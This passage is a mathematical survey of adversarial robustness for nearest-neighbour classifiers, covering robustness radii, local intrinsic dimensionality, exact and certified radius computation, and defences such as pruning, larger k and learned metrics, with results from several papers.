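Suppose instead that the attacker wants the target to drop down the query's list. The query moves directly away from the target, which starts at distance v, and another stored point lies farther away at distance u. The same algebra as before shows that the other point overtakes the target once

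$$\delta > \frac{u^2-v^2}{2(v^2-uv\cos\theta)},$$

provided that u·cos θ is less than v. For a target at rank 1 and another point at rank 100 with ℓ = 50, this takes a δ of 0.10 if their directions are perpendicular and 0.22 if the angle is 60°. If the angle is less than about 24°, the other point never overtakes the target, because it stays farther from the query however far the query retreats.

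When the data are evenly spread, enough other points lie in favourable directions for the average to match the target-centric result. The ball that reaches the target grows to radius (1 + δ)v and still contains the entire original ball, so every point that was closer than the target remains closer. The expected number of points inside it rises to $m(1+\delta)^\ell$, which equals j when $\delta = (j/m)^{1/\ell}-1$.

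## When a changed ranking changes the predicted class

Reordering a query's neighbours does not change the vote if they all have the same label. With two classes and an odd k, the prediction changes only when the other class gains a majority among the k voters.

### The robustness radius for one neighbour

In symbols, Wang and colleagues define the robustness radius of a classifier f at a query x as

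$$\rho(f,x) = \inf\{\|x'-x\| : f(x') \ne f(x)\}.$$

For k = 1, two distances are enough for a lower bound. Let a be the distance from the query to the nearest stored point of the predicted class, and b the distance to the nearest stored point of any other class. Since a move of length s changes every distance by at most s, the same-class point is then at most a + s away and every other-class point is at least b − s away. The label therefore holds as long as a + s is less than b − s, or

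$$2s < b - a, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \rho \ge \frac{b-a}{2}.$$

The proof needs only the triangle inequality and makes no assumption about LID or the distribution of the data. Touza (2026), in *Evolutionary Adaptive Metric Learning*, proves a version for distance measures that vary from place to place. This version multiplies s by a constant that limits how fast distances can change as the query moves.

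The bound is exact when the query lies on the line between the two points. In the opening example it gives 0.1, the distance at which the label flipped. The true radius can be much larger if the two points lie in similar directions from the query, but it never exceeds b. According to *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026), Saralajew, Holdijk and Villmann proved a similar tight lower bound for classifiers that compare the query with a few prototypes.

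If the stored points can also move, the condition becomes 4s < b − a. The same factor of four appears in the earlier result on sets of k neighbours, and *A Geometric Theory of Robust Fairness Audits* (2026) proves that it cannot be reduced for such sets.

### A vote among k neighbours

The same argument works for any odd k and two classes. Let q = (k + 1)/2, the number of votes needed to win. Write $a_q$ for the distance to the q-th nearest stored point of the predicted class and $b_q$ for the distance to the q-th nearest of the other class. Whichever class has its q-th point closer wins the vote, because it collects q votes first. A move of length s raises $a_q$ by at most s and lowers $b_q$ by at most s, so the label holds while

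$$2s < b_q - a_q.$$

In the opening example with k = 3, the second-nearest red point is 8 away and the second-nearest blue point is 9 away, so no move shorter than about 0.5 can change the label. That radius is five times the one for k = 1.

If v of the k voters have the predicted label, the attacker must replace v − (k − 1)/2 of them with points of the other class. With k = 5, that means replacing one voter if the vote is 3–2 and three if it is 5–0. The replacements may also lie in different directions, so moving the query towards one moves it away from another.

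Touza's theorem also covers k neighbours, but like the earlier bound based on the gap between neighbours k and k + 1, it guarantees that the whole set of voters stays the same. The label can stay the same even if some voters change. Suppose LID is 50, k = 5, the three nearest points are red, and the third-nearest blue point has rank 20. If the distance to the 100th-nearest point is 1, the query can move up to about 0.0017 without changing the set of voters, and up to about 0.018 without changing the label.

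### Two opposite cases

High LID and a fragile label can occur separately. The table compares two queries with k = 1, using typical distances under the power law, scaled so that the 100th nearest neighbour of each query is at distance 1. The first query's near neighbours are all red, and the blue class begins at distance 3. Around the second query, red and blue points are thoroughly mixed, and the two nearest points have different labels.

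| | High LID, separated classes | Low LID, mixed labels |
|---|---|---|
| LID | 50 | 2 |
| Distance to nearest same-class point | 0.91 | 0.10 |
| Distance to nearest other-class point | 3.00 | 0.14 |
| Typical move to bring rank 100 to rank 1 | 0.09 | 0.90 |
| Label safe against moves shorter than | 1.04 | 0.02 |

An attacker can easily change the order of the first query's neighbours, but its label stays the same even after a move longer than the distance to the nearest stored point. The second query's ranking is much harder to change by a hundred places, but a change of one place is enough to change its label. A move of 0.029 can do this if its two nearest neighbours lie in perpendicular directions.

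More data widens the difference in robustness between the two queries. With a hundred times as many stored points, the second query's neighbours are ten times closer, and the move needed to flip its label shrinks to 0.0029. For the first query, extra red points bring the nearest neighbour closer without changing the distance to the blue class, so the guarantee improves slightly.

The first case also shows that an LID estimate can be very misleading when extrapolated beyond the neighbours used to compute it. The number of points within a given distance stops growing in the empty gap between the classes, but extending the power law with ℓ = 50 from distance 1 to distance 3 would multiply that number by about $7\times10^{23}$. The distances to the hundred nearest points give no indication of the gap.

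### What high LID needs to cause a misclassification

High LID makes a label easy to change only if points of the other class lie within the range where the power law holds. These points need not be among the very nearest, because the required δ grows only logarithmically with the target's rank.

The directions of the neighbours must also be favourable, as in the earlier calculation for a single rival. With k > 1, a single move must bring enough other-class points into the vote. The absolute length of that move must also be within the attacker's limit.

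A changed prediction is a mistake only if the input still belongs to its original class. Wang and colleagues found that effective attacks with a radius of 3 on images of the handwritten digit 1 added a faint stroke or the shadow of a 7, and that the true class became ambiguous even to people. A changed prediction on such an image may be reasonable.

*A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) reports that in four real image data sets, the distance between classes is far larger than the perturbations typically used in attack experiments. It also proves that such separation is enough for an accurate and robust classifier to exist.

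A nearest-neighbour classifier may still fall short of that ideal, because it has only the stored points to represent each class. If the classes are more than 2r apart, then b exceeds 2r for a query from either class, so the robustness radius is greater than r − a/2. This lower bound approaches r only when a same-class point lies close to the query, which takes many stored points when LID is high. If the classes are 1 apart, the typical nearest-neighbour distances in the earlier example with a million points give a guaranteed radius of 0.50 at ℓ = 2, 0.25 at ℓ = 20 and 0.06 at ℓ = 100. These figures are cautious, since the nearest stored point of the other class is usually farther away than the edge of that class.

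High LID can therefore weaken the guarantee for separated classes because same-class points are far away, even if no near neighbour belongs to another class. No learning method can always avoid this kind of data shortage. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) proves that for any data set size there are families of distributions on which a perfectly robust classifier exists and a simple method learns to classify unperturbed inputs perfectly, but every learning method with that much data averages less than 51 per cent accuracy under attack over the family.

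### Fixed k and mixed labels

To study what happens as data accumulate, Wang and colleagues needed a measure that combines robustness with accuracy, because a classifier that always gives the same answer is perfectly robust. They use astuteness, the probability that a random labelled input (x, y) receives the correct label and has a robustness radius of at least r:

$$\mathrm{Ast}(f,r) = \Pr\big(\rho(f,x) \ge r,\; f(x) = y\big).$$

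At r = 0, this is ordinary accuracy.

Let η(x) be the probability that an input at x has label 1. Labels are mixed at x if η(x) lies strictly between 0 and 1, either because the classes overlap or some labels are wrong. Wang and colleagues proved that if η is continuous around such a point and the data have a density, the robustness radius of k-NN with a fixed k converges to zero as the number of stored points grows. Astuteness in a region of mixed labels therefore falls to zero for every positive r.

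The proof places many small, non-overlapping balls near x. Once there are enough stored points, each ball contains at least k of them, so the votes at the centres of different balls are independent. At every centre, label 0 and label 1 each have some fixed chance of winning the vote. With enough balls, each label almost certainly wins at some centre, so the attacker can change the prediction by moving the query to a centre with the opposite result. Because the balls can be arbitrarily close to x, the required move shrinks to zero.

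Suppose 90 per cent of labels near x are red and 10 per cent are blue. With k = 1, a given ball gives a blue prediction with probability 0.1, so 29 balls give a 95 per cent chance of at least one blue prediction. With k = 5, the probability of a blue majority falls to about 0.0086, and it takes about 350 balls to reach the same 95 per cent chance. With k = 101, it takes more than $10^{24}$. A larger k can therefore protect a data set of realistic size, although any fixed k fails in the limit.

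The theorem does not use LID, and labels can be mixed in any number of dimensions. It also shows that a classifier can be accurate without being robust. If 10 per cent of the labels are blue in every region, then in the limit of infinite training data the 1-NN rule is right 82 per cent of the time, but its astuteness is zero at any positive radius.

These blue votes cannot occur where every label in the surrounding region is the same. Wang and colleagues proved that k-NN with a fixed k keeps a robustness radius of r at any point where all labels within a distance slightly greater than r are the same.

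### Letting k grow

Robustness returns in mixed regions if k grows quickly enough with the number of stored points n. Wang and colleagues proved that k of order

$$\sqrt{d\,n\log n}$$

is sufficient, where d is the number of coordinates. The region where k-NN has robustness radius r then approaches the corresponding region for the Bayes optimal classifier, which gives each location its more probable label.

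An attacker can choose any nearby location, so the vote has to be right at all of them. With k this large, the share of each label among the voters is close to its expected value in every ball that contains k stored points, so an attacker cannot find a ball in which chance has produced the wrong majority. The factor d appears because balls in more dimensions can enclose more combinations of points. Since d is the number of coordinates, the bound does not improve when LID is low.

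The required k can be impractically large. For 2,000 points in the plane, $\sqrt{dn\log n}$ is about 170. For 2,000 images with 784 pixels each, it is about 3,450, which is more than the number of images. These figures omit the theorem's constants and indicate only the order of magnitude, but Wang and colleagues also considered k of this size too large for practical use. They left open whether k must be this large.

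Their experiments therefore tested a modified 1-NN rule that first removes some training points, rather than k-NN with a large k. They compared it with ordinary 1-NN and with two versions that added adversarial examples to the stored points. The data were 2,000 points forming two interlocking half-moons in the plane, 2,000 images of the digits 1 and 7, and 500 abalones described by seven measurements. The most direct attack moved the query straight towards the nearest training point of another class.

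Under this attack, the modified rule was the most accurate at every attack radius on the half-moon and abalone data. On the digits, it was slightly less accurate than the others at small radii and more accurate at large ones. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to the small number of digit images relative to their 784 coordinates. The results support removing troublesome points when data are dense, but they do not test the theorem about large k.

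The researchers also tested attacks they had designed against a substitute neural network. These were less effective than attacks designed against a substitute that, like a nearest-neighbour classifier, compares the query with stored examples. The network-based attacks spread the change over many pixels. Brightening a pixel that is dark in nearly all images of both digits increases the query's distance to both classes, so the nearest neighbour may stay the same.

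### Robust consistency

A classifier that converges to the Bayes optimal rule may be less robust than it could be, because that rule may be fragile. Suppose the more probable label alternates over distances much shorter than r. The Bayes optimal rule then has astuteness zero at radius r, while a classifier that always predicts one label is astute on about half the inputs. *Robustness for Non-Parametric Classification* (2019) therefore proposed a different ideal, the r-optimal classifier, which has the greatest possible astuteness at radius r.

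Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri (2020), in *When are Non-Parametric Methods Robust?*, call a method r-consistent if its astuteness at any radius slightly below r approaches or exceeds this best possible value as the training set grows. They prove that k-NN is r-consistent whenever the classes are more than 2r apart and k/n tends to zero. Even k = 1 is enough, since labels are never mixed. For overlapping classes, first pruning the training set to leave a gap of more than 2r between classes gives the same result.

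Separation between the classes does not make every local method robust. Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri give the example of a histogram classifier, which divides the space into cells and takes a vote in each. One class occupies the interval from 0 to 0.25 and the other the interval from 0.5 to 1. The cell between them is empty and takes the second class's label by default. An input at 0.24 therefore changes class after a move of just over 0.01, although the nearest input of the second class is 0.26 away. A 1-NN classifier copies the label of the nearest stored point wherever the query lies, so with enough data its boundary would be near the middle of the gap.

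In the researchers' test on half-moons without noise, the astuteness of 1-NN at radius 0.1 rose towards 1 as the training set grew, while that of the histogram fell to about 0.5. With noise and pruning, astuteness at radius 0.09 approached 0.8 for 1-NN and 0.7 for the histogram. Both radii are in the maximum norm.

*Consistent Non-Parametric Methods for Maximizing Robustness* (Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri, 2021) bears on whether k must be as large as Wang and colleagues required. Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri replaced the fixed radius r with a region that adapts to each input and contains the points closer to that input than to any point where the other label is at least as probable. They proved that k-NN becomes robust over almost all of this region, without losing accuracy, if k/n tends to zero and k grows faster than log n. If k grows more slowly, this fails for some distributions, including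 inputs spread evenly from 0 to 1 with η(x) = x.

The logarithm arises because the number of different groups of neighbours that an attacker can reach grows as a power of n, while the probability of a misleading majority in any one group falls exponentially with k. For all the groups to be reliable, k must therefore grow faster than the logarithm of their number. This result uses a different definition of robustness, so it does not settle the earlier question, but it suggests that k of order $\sqrt{dn\log n}$ is larger than most purposes require.

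### Risk near the boundary

These consistency results describe the limit of unlimited data and say nothing about how quickly a classifier approaches it. Zhang, Peng and Yang (2026), in *Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks*, measure the remaining error. They define a classifier's adversarial excess risk as its error rate when an attacker can move each input by up to r, minus the Bayes minimum without attacks. They compare it with the ordinary excess risk $E_0$, which is the same difference without an attacker, and with the boundary susceptibility $B_r$, the probability that a random input lies within r of a place where the classifier gives a different label. For every classifier and every distribution,

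$$\tfrac12\,(E_0 + B_r) \;\le\; E_r \;\le\; E_0 + B_r.$$

The proof is done one input at a time. If the classifier gives the same label everywhere within r of the input, the attacker gains nothing, and the input contributes only its ordinary excess risk. If the classifier gives both labels within r, the input is counted in $B_r$, and the attacker can always cause an error. The Bayes minimum at that input is between 0 and 1/2, so the input contributes an excess between 1/2 and 1.

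The inequality also applies to k-NN. With unlimited data and 10 per cent blue labels everywhere, the 1-NN rule has an ordinary error of 18 per cent. The Bayes minimum is 10 per cent, so $E_0$ is 0.08. Every input is close to a change of label, so $B_r$ is 1. The bounds are therefore 0.54 and 1.08. The attacker always succeeds, so the true value is $1 - 0.1 = 0.9$.

Zhang and colleagues then ask how low the adversarial excess risk can be when a method must cope with the hardest distribution in a broad class. The answer depends on how smoothly η varies, described by an exponent β, and on how rarely η is close to 1/2, described by an exponent α. When η is equally smooth in all directions and αβ < 1, the best achievable rate, up to constants, is

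$$n^{-\beta(1+\alpha)/(2\beta+d)} + r^{\beta(1+\alpha)/(\beta+1)}.$$

The first term comes from learning from a limited sample. The second comes from the attack and remains even if the distribution is known exactly. For d = 1, β = 1, α = 1/2, n = 10,000 and r = 0.01, the terms are 0.010 and 0.032. More data would reduce only the first. If η is smoother in some directions than in others, the roughest direction determines the second term.

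The added error under attack comes from small regions where the more probable label differs from that of the surroundings. A classifier can ignore such a region and misclassify the inputs in it, or draw a boundary around it and expose nearby inputs to attack. The best choice is to smooth over more of these regions than one would without an attacker, which can reduce ordinary accuracy. In the example above, a method that also achieves the best ordinary rate has an adversarial rate of about 0.046 instead of 0.032.

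The theory assumes that the data fill a d-dimensional cube, so LID equals d throughout its interior. In this setting, more dimensions mainly make the classifier harder to learn. Raising d from 1 to 50 in the example increases the first term from 0.010 to about 0.77 and leaves the second at 0.032. The formula's omitted constants may depend on d, but the rate at which the attack's effect grows with r does not.

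These rates are the best that any method can achieve. Zhang and colleagues achieve them with local polynomial classifiers, which fit a polynomial to the labels in each small cell, but do not prove that k-NN does too. In a test on 569 breast cancer cases with three features, their method had an average error of 6.4 per cent over a range of attack radii. Two nearest-neighbour rules designed for robustness, k-NN after pruning and the modified 1-NN rule of Wang and colleagues, had errors of 8.9 and 9.6 per cent.

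Xing, Song and Cheng (2020) derived rates for k-NN when each query moves a fixed distance in a random direction, in *Predictive Power of Nearest Neighbors Algorithm under Random Perturbation*. They argue that the analysis by Wang and colleagues leaves out the area near the decision boundary, where errors are most likely. With smooth η and the best choice of k, perturbations much shorter than $n^{-2/(d+4)}$ have almost no effect on the error. For a million stored points, that threshold is about 0.01 in two dimensions and 0.32 in 20, again ignoring constants. The threshold is higher in 20 dimensions because the error on unperturbed inputs is larger, which hides the effect of small perturbations.

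Xing and colleagues also found that certain non-random perturbations increase the error only by a constant factor, much less than in the worst case. Zhang and colleagues explain that in a related 2021 analysis by Xing and others, the attack is chosen without reference to the fitted classifier and adds only $r^{\beta(1+\alpha)}$ to the error. With β = 1, α = 1/2 and r = 0.01, this is 0.001, compared with 0.032 for an attacker who can exploit the fitted classifier's boundary.

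## Computing and enlarging the robustness radius

The bound $(b-a)/2$ requires only two distances, but the true robustness radius can be much larger. Researchers can compute the exact radius when k = 1, even for large image collections, but for larger k they can usually compute only a lower and an upper bound, which can be far apart.

### Voronoi cells

The Voronoi cell of a stored point contains every location at least as close to it as to any other stored point. *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples* (2018) explains that a 1-NN classifier gives a query the label of the stored point whose cell contains it, and that every cell is convex under Euclidean distance. The query's robustness radius is therefore the shortest distance from it to a cell of another class. When the stored points densely cover a surface, their cells are elongated at right angles to it, so the shortest route into another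 cell tends to run along the surface, like the sideways move in the earlier example of a query above a plane.

Constructing all the cells is feasible only in a few dimensions. It takes on the order of $n\log n + n^{\lceil d/2\rceil}$ steps, and for images with 784 pixels the exponent is 392. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Nearest Neighbor Classifiers*, avoid this by measuring the distance to one cell at a time. Let x be the query, z a stored point of another class, and $u_1, u_2, \dots$ the stored points of the predicted class. The shortest move v that brings the query at least as close to z as to every $u_i$ solves

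$$\min_v \tfrac12\|v\|^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \|x+v-z\|^2 \le \|x+v-u_i\|^2 \ \text{ for all } i.$$

The terms in $\|v\|^2$ cancel, which leaves

$$2\,v\cdot(z-u_i) \ge \|x-z\|^2-\|x-u_i\|^2.$$

Each of these linear conditions keeps the moved query on z's side of one bisector. Minimizing the squared length of the move under these conditions is a convex quadratic program, which standard methods solve in polynomial time. Other points of z's class need no conditions, because the label still changes if one of them is nearest instead. The robustness radius is the length of the shortest solution over all choices of z.

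### An example in the plane

Suppose the query is at (0, 0), two red points are at (−1, 5) and (2, −4), and a blue point is at (5, 5). The nearest point is red, at distance 4.47, and the blue point is 7.07 away. For a move $(v_1, v_2)$, the two conditions are

$$v_1 \ge 2 \qquad\text{and}\qquad v_1+3v_2 \ge 5.$$

The shortest move that meets both is (2, 1), with length 2.24. After this move, all three stored points are exactly 5 away. Using either bisector alone would not give this answer. The closest point on the first bisector is (2, 0), but there the red point at (2, −4) is still nearer than the blue one.

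| Calculation | Length | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Half the gap between the nearest red and blue distances | 1.30 | Lower bound |
| Distance to the farther of the two bisectors | 2.00 | Lower bound |
| Quadratic program | 2.24 | Exact radius |
| Straight move towards the blue point | 2.83 | Upper bound |

A successful attack gives only an upper bound on the robustness radius. A certified lower bound is a proof that no shorter perturbation can change the label. Wang, Liu and colleagues show that the shortest perturbation that changes the label does not always lie on a straight line to a stored point of another class, contrary to a claim by Sitawarin and Wagner. They also show that the perturbation found along such a line can be longer than the optimum by any factor.

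### Making the exact calculation fast

Each quadratic program has a dual, a second problem in which every permitted solution gives a lower bound on the first. It assigns a weight $\lambda_i \ge 0$ to each same-class point. With $c_i = \tfrac12(\|x-z\|^2-\|x-u_i\|^2)$, any such weights satisfy

$$\tfrac12\|v\|^2 \;\ge\; \sum_i \lambda_i c_i - \tfrac12\Big\|\sum_i\lambda_i(z-u_i)\Big\|^2$$

for every move v that reaches z's cell. In the example, a weight of 1/3 on the red point at (−1, 5) alone makes the right-hand side 2, so the move must have length at least 2.00. Weights of 5/18 and 1/9 on the two red points raise it to 2.5, which corresponds to the exact radius of 2.24.

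These bounds avoid most of the computation. The program considers other-class points from nearest to farthest and skips any whose lower bound exceeds the shortest attack found so far. For an MNIST digit, about 54,000 stored images belong to other classes, but with sorting and screening, Wang, Liu and colleagues solved only 2.5 quadratic programs per digit on average. The solutions were also sparse, with about 50 non-zero weights out of 7,600. The best location in a cell therefore lay on about 50 bisectors, compared with two in the plane example. Their solver adjusts one weight at a time and leaves the rest at zero.

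They tested the methods on 100 correctly classified images from each of two collections.

| Method | MNIST: mean length | MNIST: seconds for 100 images | Fashion-MNIST: mean length | Fashion-MNIST: seconds for 100 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certified lower bound from single bisectors | 1.370 | 102 | 1.073 | 101 |
| Exact radius | 1.491 | 178 | 1.128 | 131 |
| Attack using one quadratic program | 1.530 | 44 | 1.142 | 38 |
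| Attack on a smoothed substitute | 1.616 | 164 | 1.264 | 146 |
| Straight move towards a nearby other-class image | 1.851 | 145 | 1.446 | 116 |

The straight-line move overestimated the radius by 24 per cent on MNIST and 28 per cent on Fashion-MNIST. Solving a single quadratic program came within 3 per cent of the radius and took less time.

For the maximum norm, linear programs replace the quadratic ones. When an attacker could change each MNIST pixel by up to 0.1, the error of 1-NN rose from 3.4 to 27.1 per cent. The error of a small convolutional neural network rose from 1.1 to 81.7 per cent, and a verification method could not guarantee the network's answer for any image. On Fashion-MNIST, 1-NN did only slightly better than the network under attack, with an error of 78.3 per cent compared with 81.9. Wang, Liu and colleagues do not claim that 1-NN is the better model, since on more complex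 images, such as those in CIFAR, it is inaccurate even without an attack.

### More than one voter

With k > 1, each region of constant vote corresponds to a set of k stored points, which are the k nearest neighbours of every location in the region. There are $\binom{n}{k}$ such sets, and up to k(n − k) bisectors define each region. For 2,000 stored points, the number of sets is 2,000 when k = 1, about 1.3 billion when k = 3 and about $2.7\times10^{14}$ when k = 5. Many of these regions are empty, but an exhaustive search still has to rule them out.

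*Robustness for Non-Parametric Classification* proposes searching only a fixed number of regions. The program takes the 50 nearest training points with a different label, finds the region around each, and computes the shortest move into it. With k > 1, the program must skip a region if the neighbours voting there outvote the training point inside it. The length of the shortest remaining move is an upper bound on the radius.

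This shortcut was very accurate for k = 1, where the exact radius was known. On nine data sets with features scaled between 0 and 1, its mean maximum-norm perturbation exceeded the exact radius by at most 0.003. A direct attack towards nearby points of the other class gave values 1.2 to 2.9 times the exact radius. Moving in a straight line is especially inefficient under the maximum norm because it changes many coordinates by less than the norm allows.

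*Adversarial Examples for k-Nearest Neighbor Classifiers Based on Higher-Order Voronoi Diagrams* (2020) describes a search over higher-order Voronoi cells, which are regions where every point has the same k nearest neighbours. The search expands outwards from the query through nearby cells until it finds one with a different predicted class. If it visits cells strictly in order of distance from the query, the distance to the first such cell is the exact robustness radius.

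High LID can make this search long because the set of voters may change many times before the label does, as the earlier example with ℓ = 50 and k = 5 suggests.

Wang, Liu and colleagues compute upper and lower bounds on the radius. For the upper bound, their program selects (k + 1)/2 other-class points, enough to win the vote, and finds the smallest change to the input that brings it closer to all of them than to any same-class point. It then drops the constraints for (k − 1)/2 of the same-class points that limit the solution, since these can remain among the k nearest neighbours, and solves again.

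For the lower bound, let $C_{ij}$ be the distance from the query to the bisector between same-class point i and other-class point j, or zero if j is already closer. Let q = (k + 1)/2. To change the prediction, at least q other-class points must be among the k nearest neighbours, and each must be closer than all but at most q − 1 same-class points. For point j to meet this condition, the query must move at least the q-th largest value of $C_{ij}$ over i. Since q such points are needed, the q-th smallest of these distances over j is a lower bound on the radius.

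In a test on the digits 0 and 8, the mean bounds were as follows.

| k | Certified lower bound | Best attack found |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.27 | 2.49 |
| 3 | 2.23 | 3.09 |
| 5 | 2.20 | 3.42 |
| 9 | 2.18 | 3.79 |

Wang, Liu and colleagues call the bounds tight, but at k = 9 the upper bound is 73 per cent above the lower, which makes that hard to accept. As k increases, the lower bound falls slightly while the upper bound rises by half, so we cannot tell from these figures whether a larger k made the classifier more robust.

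### Certification by abstract interpretation

Abstract interpretation is a technique from software verification that runs a calculation on a whole set of inputs at once. The program stores a simple shape, such as a box, that contains every possible input, and at each step computes a range that contains every possible result. If every result in the final range leads to the same label, no input in the set can change the label. If the results lead to different labels, an attack may still not exist, because the range can include results that no input produces. Fassina, Ranzato and Zanella applied this technique to k-NN in 2024.

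In the plane example, let each coordinate of the query change by up to e. The simplest method computes a separate range for each squared distance and checks whether the smallest possible distance to the blue point exceeds the largest possible distance to a red one. This certifies the label for e below 0.94, but it lets the query take a different position for each distance. Bounding the difference between the two squared distances avoids this. For the blue point and the red point at (−1, 5), the difference is $24-12v_1$, which stays positive for e below 2, the exact radius in the maximum norm.

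Rounding error can also invalidate a certificate if a gap is very small. *Finite and Dynamic Stability Horizons for Nearest-Neighbor Future Structures* deals with this by rounding the ends of every range outwards. The data were 585 simulated fluid particles at three moments, with a list of five neighbours for each particle at each moment. One certificate covered all 1,755 lists, so the smallest gap in any of them determined how far it allowed each point to move, which was only about one millionth of a unit in standardised coordinates.

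### Exact radii and LID

With exact radii, researchers can test whether queries with higher LID have less robust labels. Wang, Liu and colleagues and *Robustness for Non-Parametric Classification* both compute radii but do not report LID for the queries they used, so their results do not show whether this is true.

Dataset averages are a weak substitute. In Aumüller and Ceccarello's estimates, Fashion-MNIST has a slightly higher mean LID than MNIST, and its mean radius is smaller, 1.13 compared with 1.49. But 1-NN makes about seven times as many errors on unperturbed Fashion-MNIST images as on MNIST, which suggests that Fashion-MNIST's classes lie closer together, and that alone could explain the difference in radius.

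The distance between classes matters to the robustness radius within Fashion-MNIST. With 25 features per image, the mean maximum-norm radius was 0.029 for telling T-shirts from shirts and 0.075 for telling dresses from sandals. A useful test would check whether LID still predicts the radius among queries with similar distances to their own class and to the other class.

### Removing stored points

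Adversarial pruning enlarges the margin between classes. For a chosen r, it removes as few training points as possible so that any two remaining points with different labels are at least 2r apart. It links every pair of differently labelled points closer than 2r, then removes the smallest set of points that touches every link. For two classes, a matching algorithm finds this set in about $m\sqrt n$ steps, where m is the number of links and n is the number of training points. With three or more classes, finding the smallest set is NP-hard, but a greedy method removes at most twice the minimum number of points.

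The separation of 2r does not guarantee a radius of r for every query, because a query may lie between the classes. The half-gap bound guarantees only r − a, where a is the query's distance to the nearest remaining point. In data with high LID, a may exceed r.

*Robustness for Non-Parametric Classification* reports the following results for 1-NN with r = 0.3. Each radius is measured in the maximum norm and averaged over correctly classified test inputs.

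| Data | Radius before and after | Accuracy before and after | Training points before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits 1 and 7 | 0.070 → 0.097 | 97.5% → 96.5% | 13,007 → 11,128 |
| T-shirts and shirts | 0.029 → 0.075 | 80.0% → 76.5% | 12,000 → 7,348 |
| Half-moons | 0.058 → 0.161 | 92.0% → 84.0% | 2,000 → 1,144 |
| Fourclass (two features) | 0.090 → 0.278 | 100% → 75.0% | 662 → 453 |
| Diabetes | 0.035 → 0.164 | 69.5% → 66.0% | 568 → 379 |
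| Breast cancer | 0.137 → 0.193 | 95.0% → 95.0% | 483 → 473 |

The pruned classifier had a larger mean radius on all nine data sets, but part of the gain can come from no longer predicting one of the classes. On the diabetes data, the pruned classifier's accuracy was 66.0 per cent, the same as that of a 3-NN classifier that gave every input the same label after pruning with r = 0.5. With r = 0.5, pruning left only 6,000 of the 12,000 clothing images, and accuracy on T-shirts and shirts fell to 49.5 per cent. A mean radius over correctly classified inputs leaves out these errors, so it needs to be read together with accuracy.

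The modified 1-NN rule of Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri also removes points to enlarge the margin, but it first protects those whose labels it trusts. Simply keeping the largest separated subset, they argue, gives unstable results even with many training points. Their program therefore takes a vote among

$$\frac{3\ln(2n/\delta)}{\Delta^2}$$

neighbours of each training point, where δ is the allowed probability of failure and Δ is the required margin above one half. In the experiments, they set δ = 0.1 and Δ = 0.45. With 2,000 training points, this means about 157 neighbours, of which more than 95 per cent must agree. The program protects a point if its own label matches this vote and every training point within r of it has the same confident label. It then keeps the largest separated subset that includes all protected points and applies ordinary 1-NN to it.

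In regions where the data are dense and one label is clearly more probable, this rule approaches a robustness radius of r as the sample grows, even if some labels are wrong. Ordinary 1-NN has no such guarantee there. In the comparison on nine data sets, however, adversarial pruning gave a larger exact radius on five and the same radius on four. On the half-moons, the modified rule doubled the radius and pruning multiplied it by 2.8. According to *Robustness for Non-Parametric Classification*, the difference arises because the modified rule approximates the Bayes optimal classifier, whereas pruning approximates the r-optimal classifier.

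Adding adversarial examples to the stored points, a common defence for neural networks, reduced the radius of 1-NN on eight of the nine data sets. A likely reason is that the added points keep their original label but lie closer to the other class, which narrows the margin.

### Using more voters

Increasing k changes the vote but not the distances or LID. Correctly labelled neighbours can then outvote isolated wrong labels, although the theory for mixed regions requires k to grow with the sample size. On the nine data sets, the mean perturbation found for 3-NN was 1.1 to 2.2 times the exact 1-NN radius. Accuracy changed little on most of them, but it rose from 97.5 to 98.5 per cent on the digits and from 69.5 to 75.5 per cent on the diabetes data. The 3-NN figures come from an approximate attack, so the true gain in radius may be smaller.

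### Learning the distance measure

A learned metric gives more weight to features that separate the classes, which can enlarge the margin relative to the distances between neighbours. Rescaling the features by fixed positive factors does not change the limiting LID of a smooth distribution, because the number of points in a small region still grows with the same power of its size. Rescaling can still change an LID estimate, because the estimate uses neighbours at finite distances.

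Touza lets the weights vary from place to place. A genetic algorithm chooses the weights using several combined goals, including classification accuracy and a relative margin (b − a)/(b + a) of at least 0.2 around each training point. On artificial data in which different features mattered in two regions, the local metric reached 93.2 per cent accuracy, against 91.4 for the best global metric. When eight irrelevant features were added, the local metric's accuracy fell to 83.1 per cent, while a global metric learned by the same algorithm stayed at 90.4. Across 13 public data sets, the differences between methods were not statistically significant.

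Touza's robustness guarantee is the margin divided by 2κ, where part of the constant κ comes from the change in the metric itself. With his settings, four features, data within 3 units of the centre and a typical squared distance of 1 to the reference points that define the weights, κ is about 43,000, compared with about 4.5 for a single global set of feature weights under the same limits. The local metric may be much more stable than its worst case, but the theorem does little to show this. His robustness experiments used random noise instead of attacks, and he concludes that the global metric is preferable under such noise.

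### Reducing the number of dimensions

Projecting data onto fewer directions usually lowers LID and can remove random noise that hides the true neighbours. *SVD Provably Denoises Nearest Neighbor Data* (Kannan, Shin and Woodruff, 2026) studies points from an m-dimensional subspace with Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ added to every coordinate. Its method uses singular value decomposition to find the directions in which the data vary most. The method splits the stored points into two halves and projects each half onto the main directions of the other, so that the noise in the points is independent of the noise in the directions.

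If distances between the original points are of order 1, noise can change which point is nearest once σ is well above $m^{-1/2}$. The projection still recovers the original nearest neighbour, or a point almost as close, for σ up to order $m^{-1/4}$, provided the data vary enough in all m directions. Above that level, no method can identify the nearest neighbour in general. For m = 16, the two thresholds are 0.25 and 0.5, ignoring constants.

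An attacker can avoid this protection by moving the query only in the directions that the projection keeps. If a classifier keeps 25 of 784 directions, random noise retains about 18 per cent of its length after projection, but a perturbation within those 25 directions retains its full length. The robustness radius in the original space therefore equals the radius in the reduced space, and the projection helps only if it improves the margin in the reduced space.

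Projection can raise or lower the guaranteed radius, depending on which differences it discards. Suppose the nearest same-class and other-class points are at distances 1 and 2 in the directions kept, and the discarded directions add 21 to both squared distances. The full distances are 4.69 and 5.00, so projection raises the guaranteed radius from 0.15 to 0.50. Now suppose both points are at distance 1 in the directions kept, and only the other-class point differs from the query in the discarded directions, which makes its full distance 3. Projection then reduces the guaranteed radius from 1 to 0. Principal component analysis can cause this kind of loss because it chooses directions by their variance, without using the labels.

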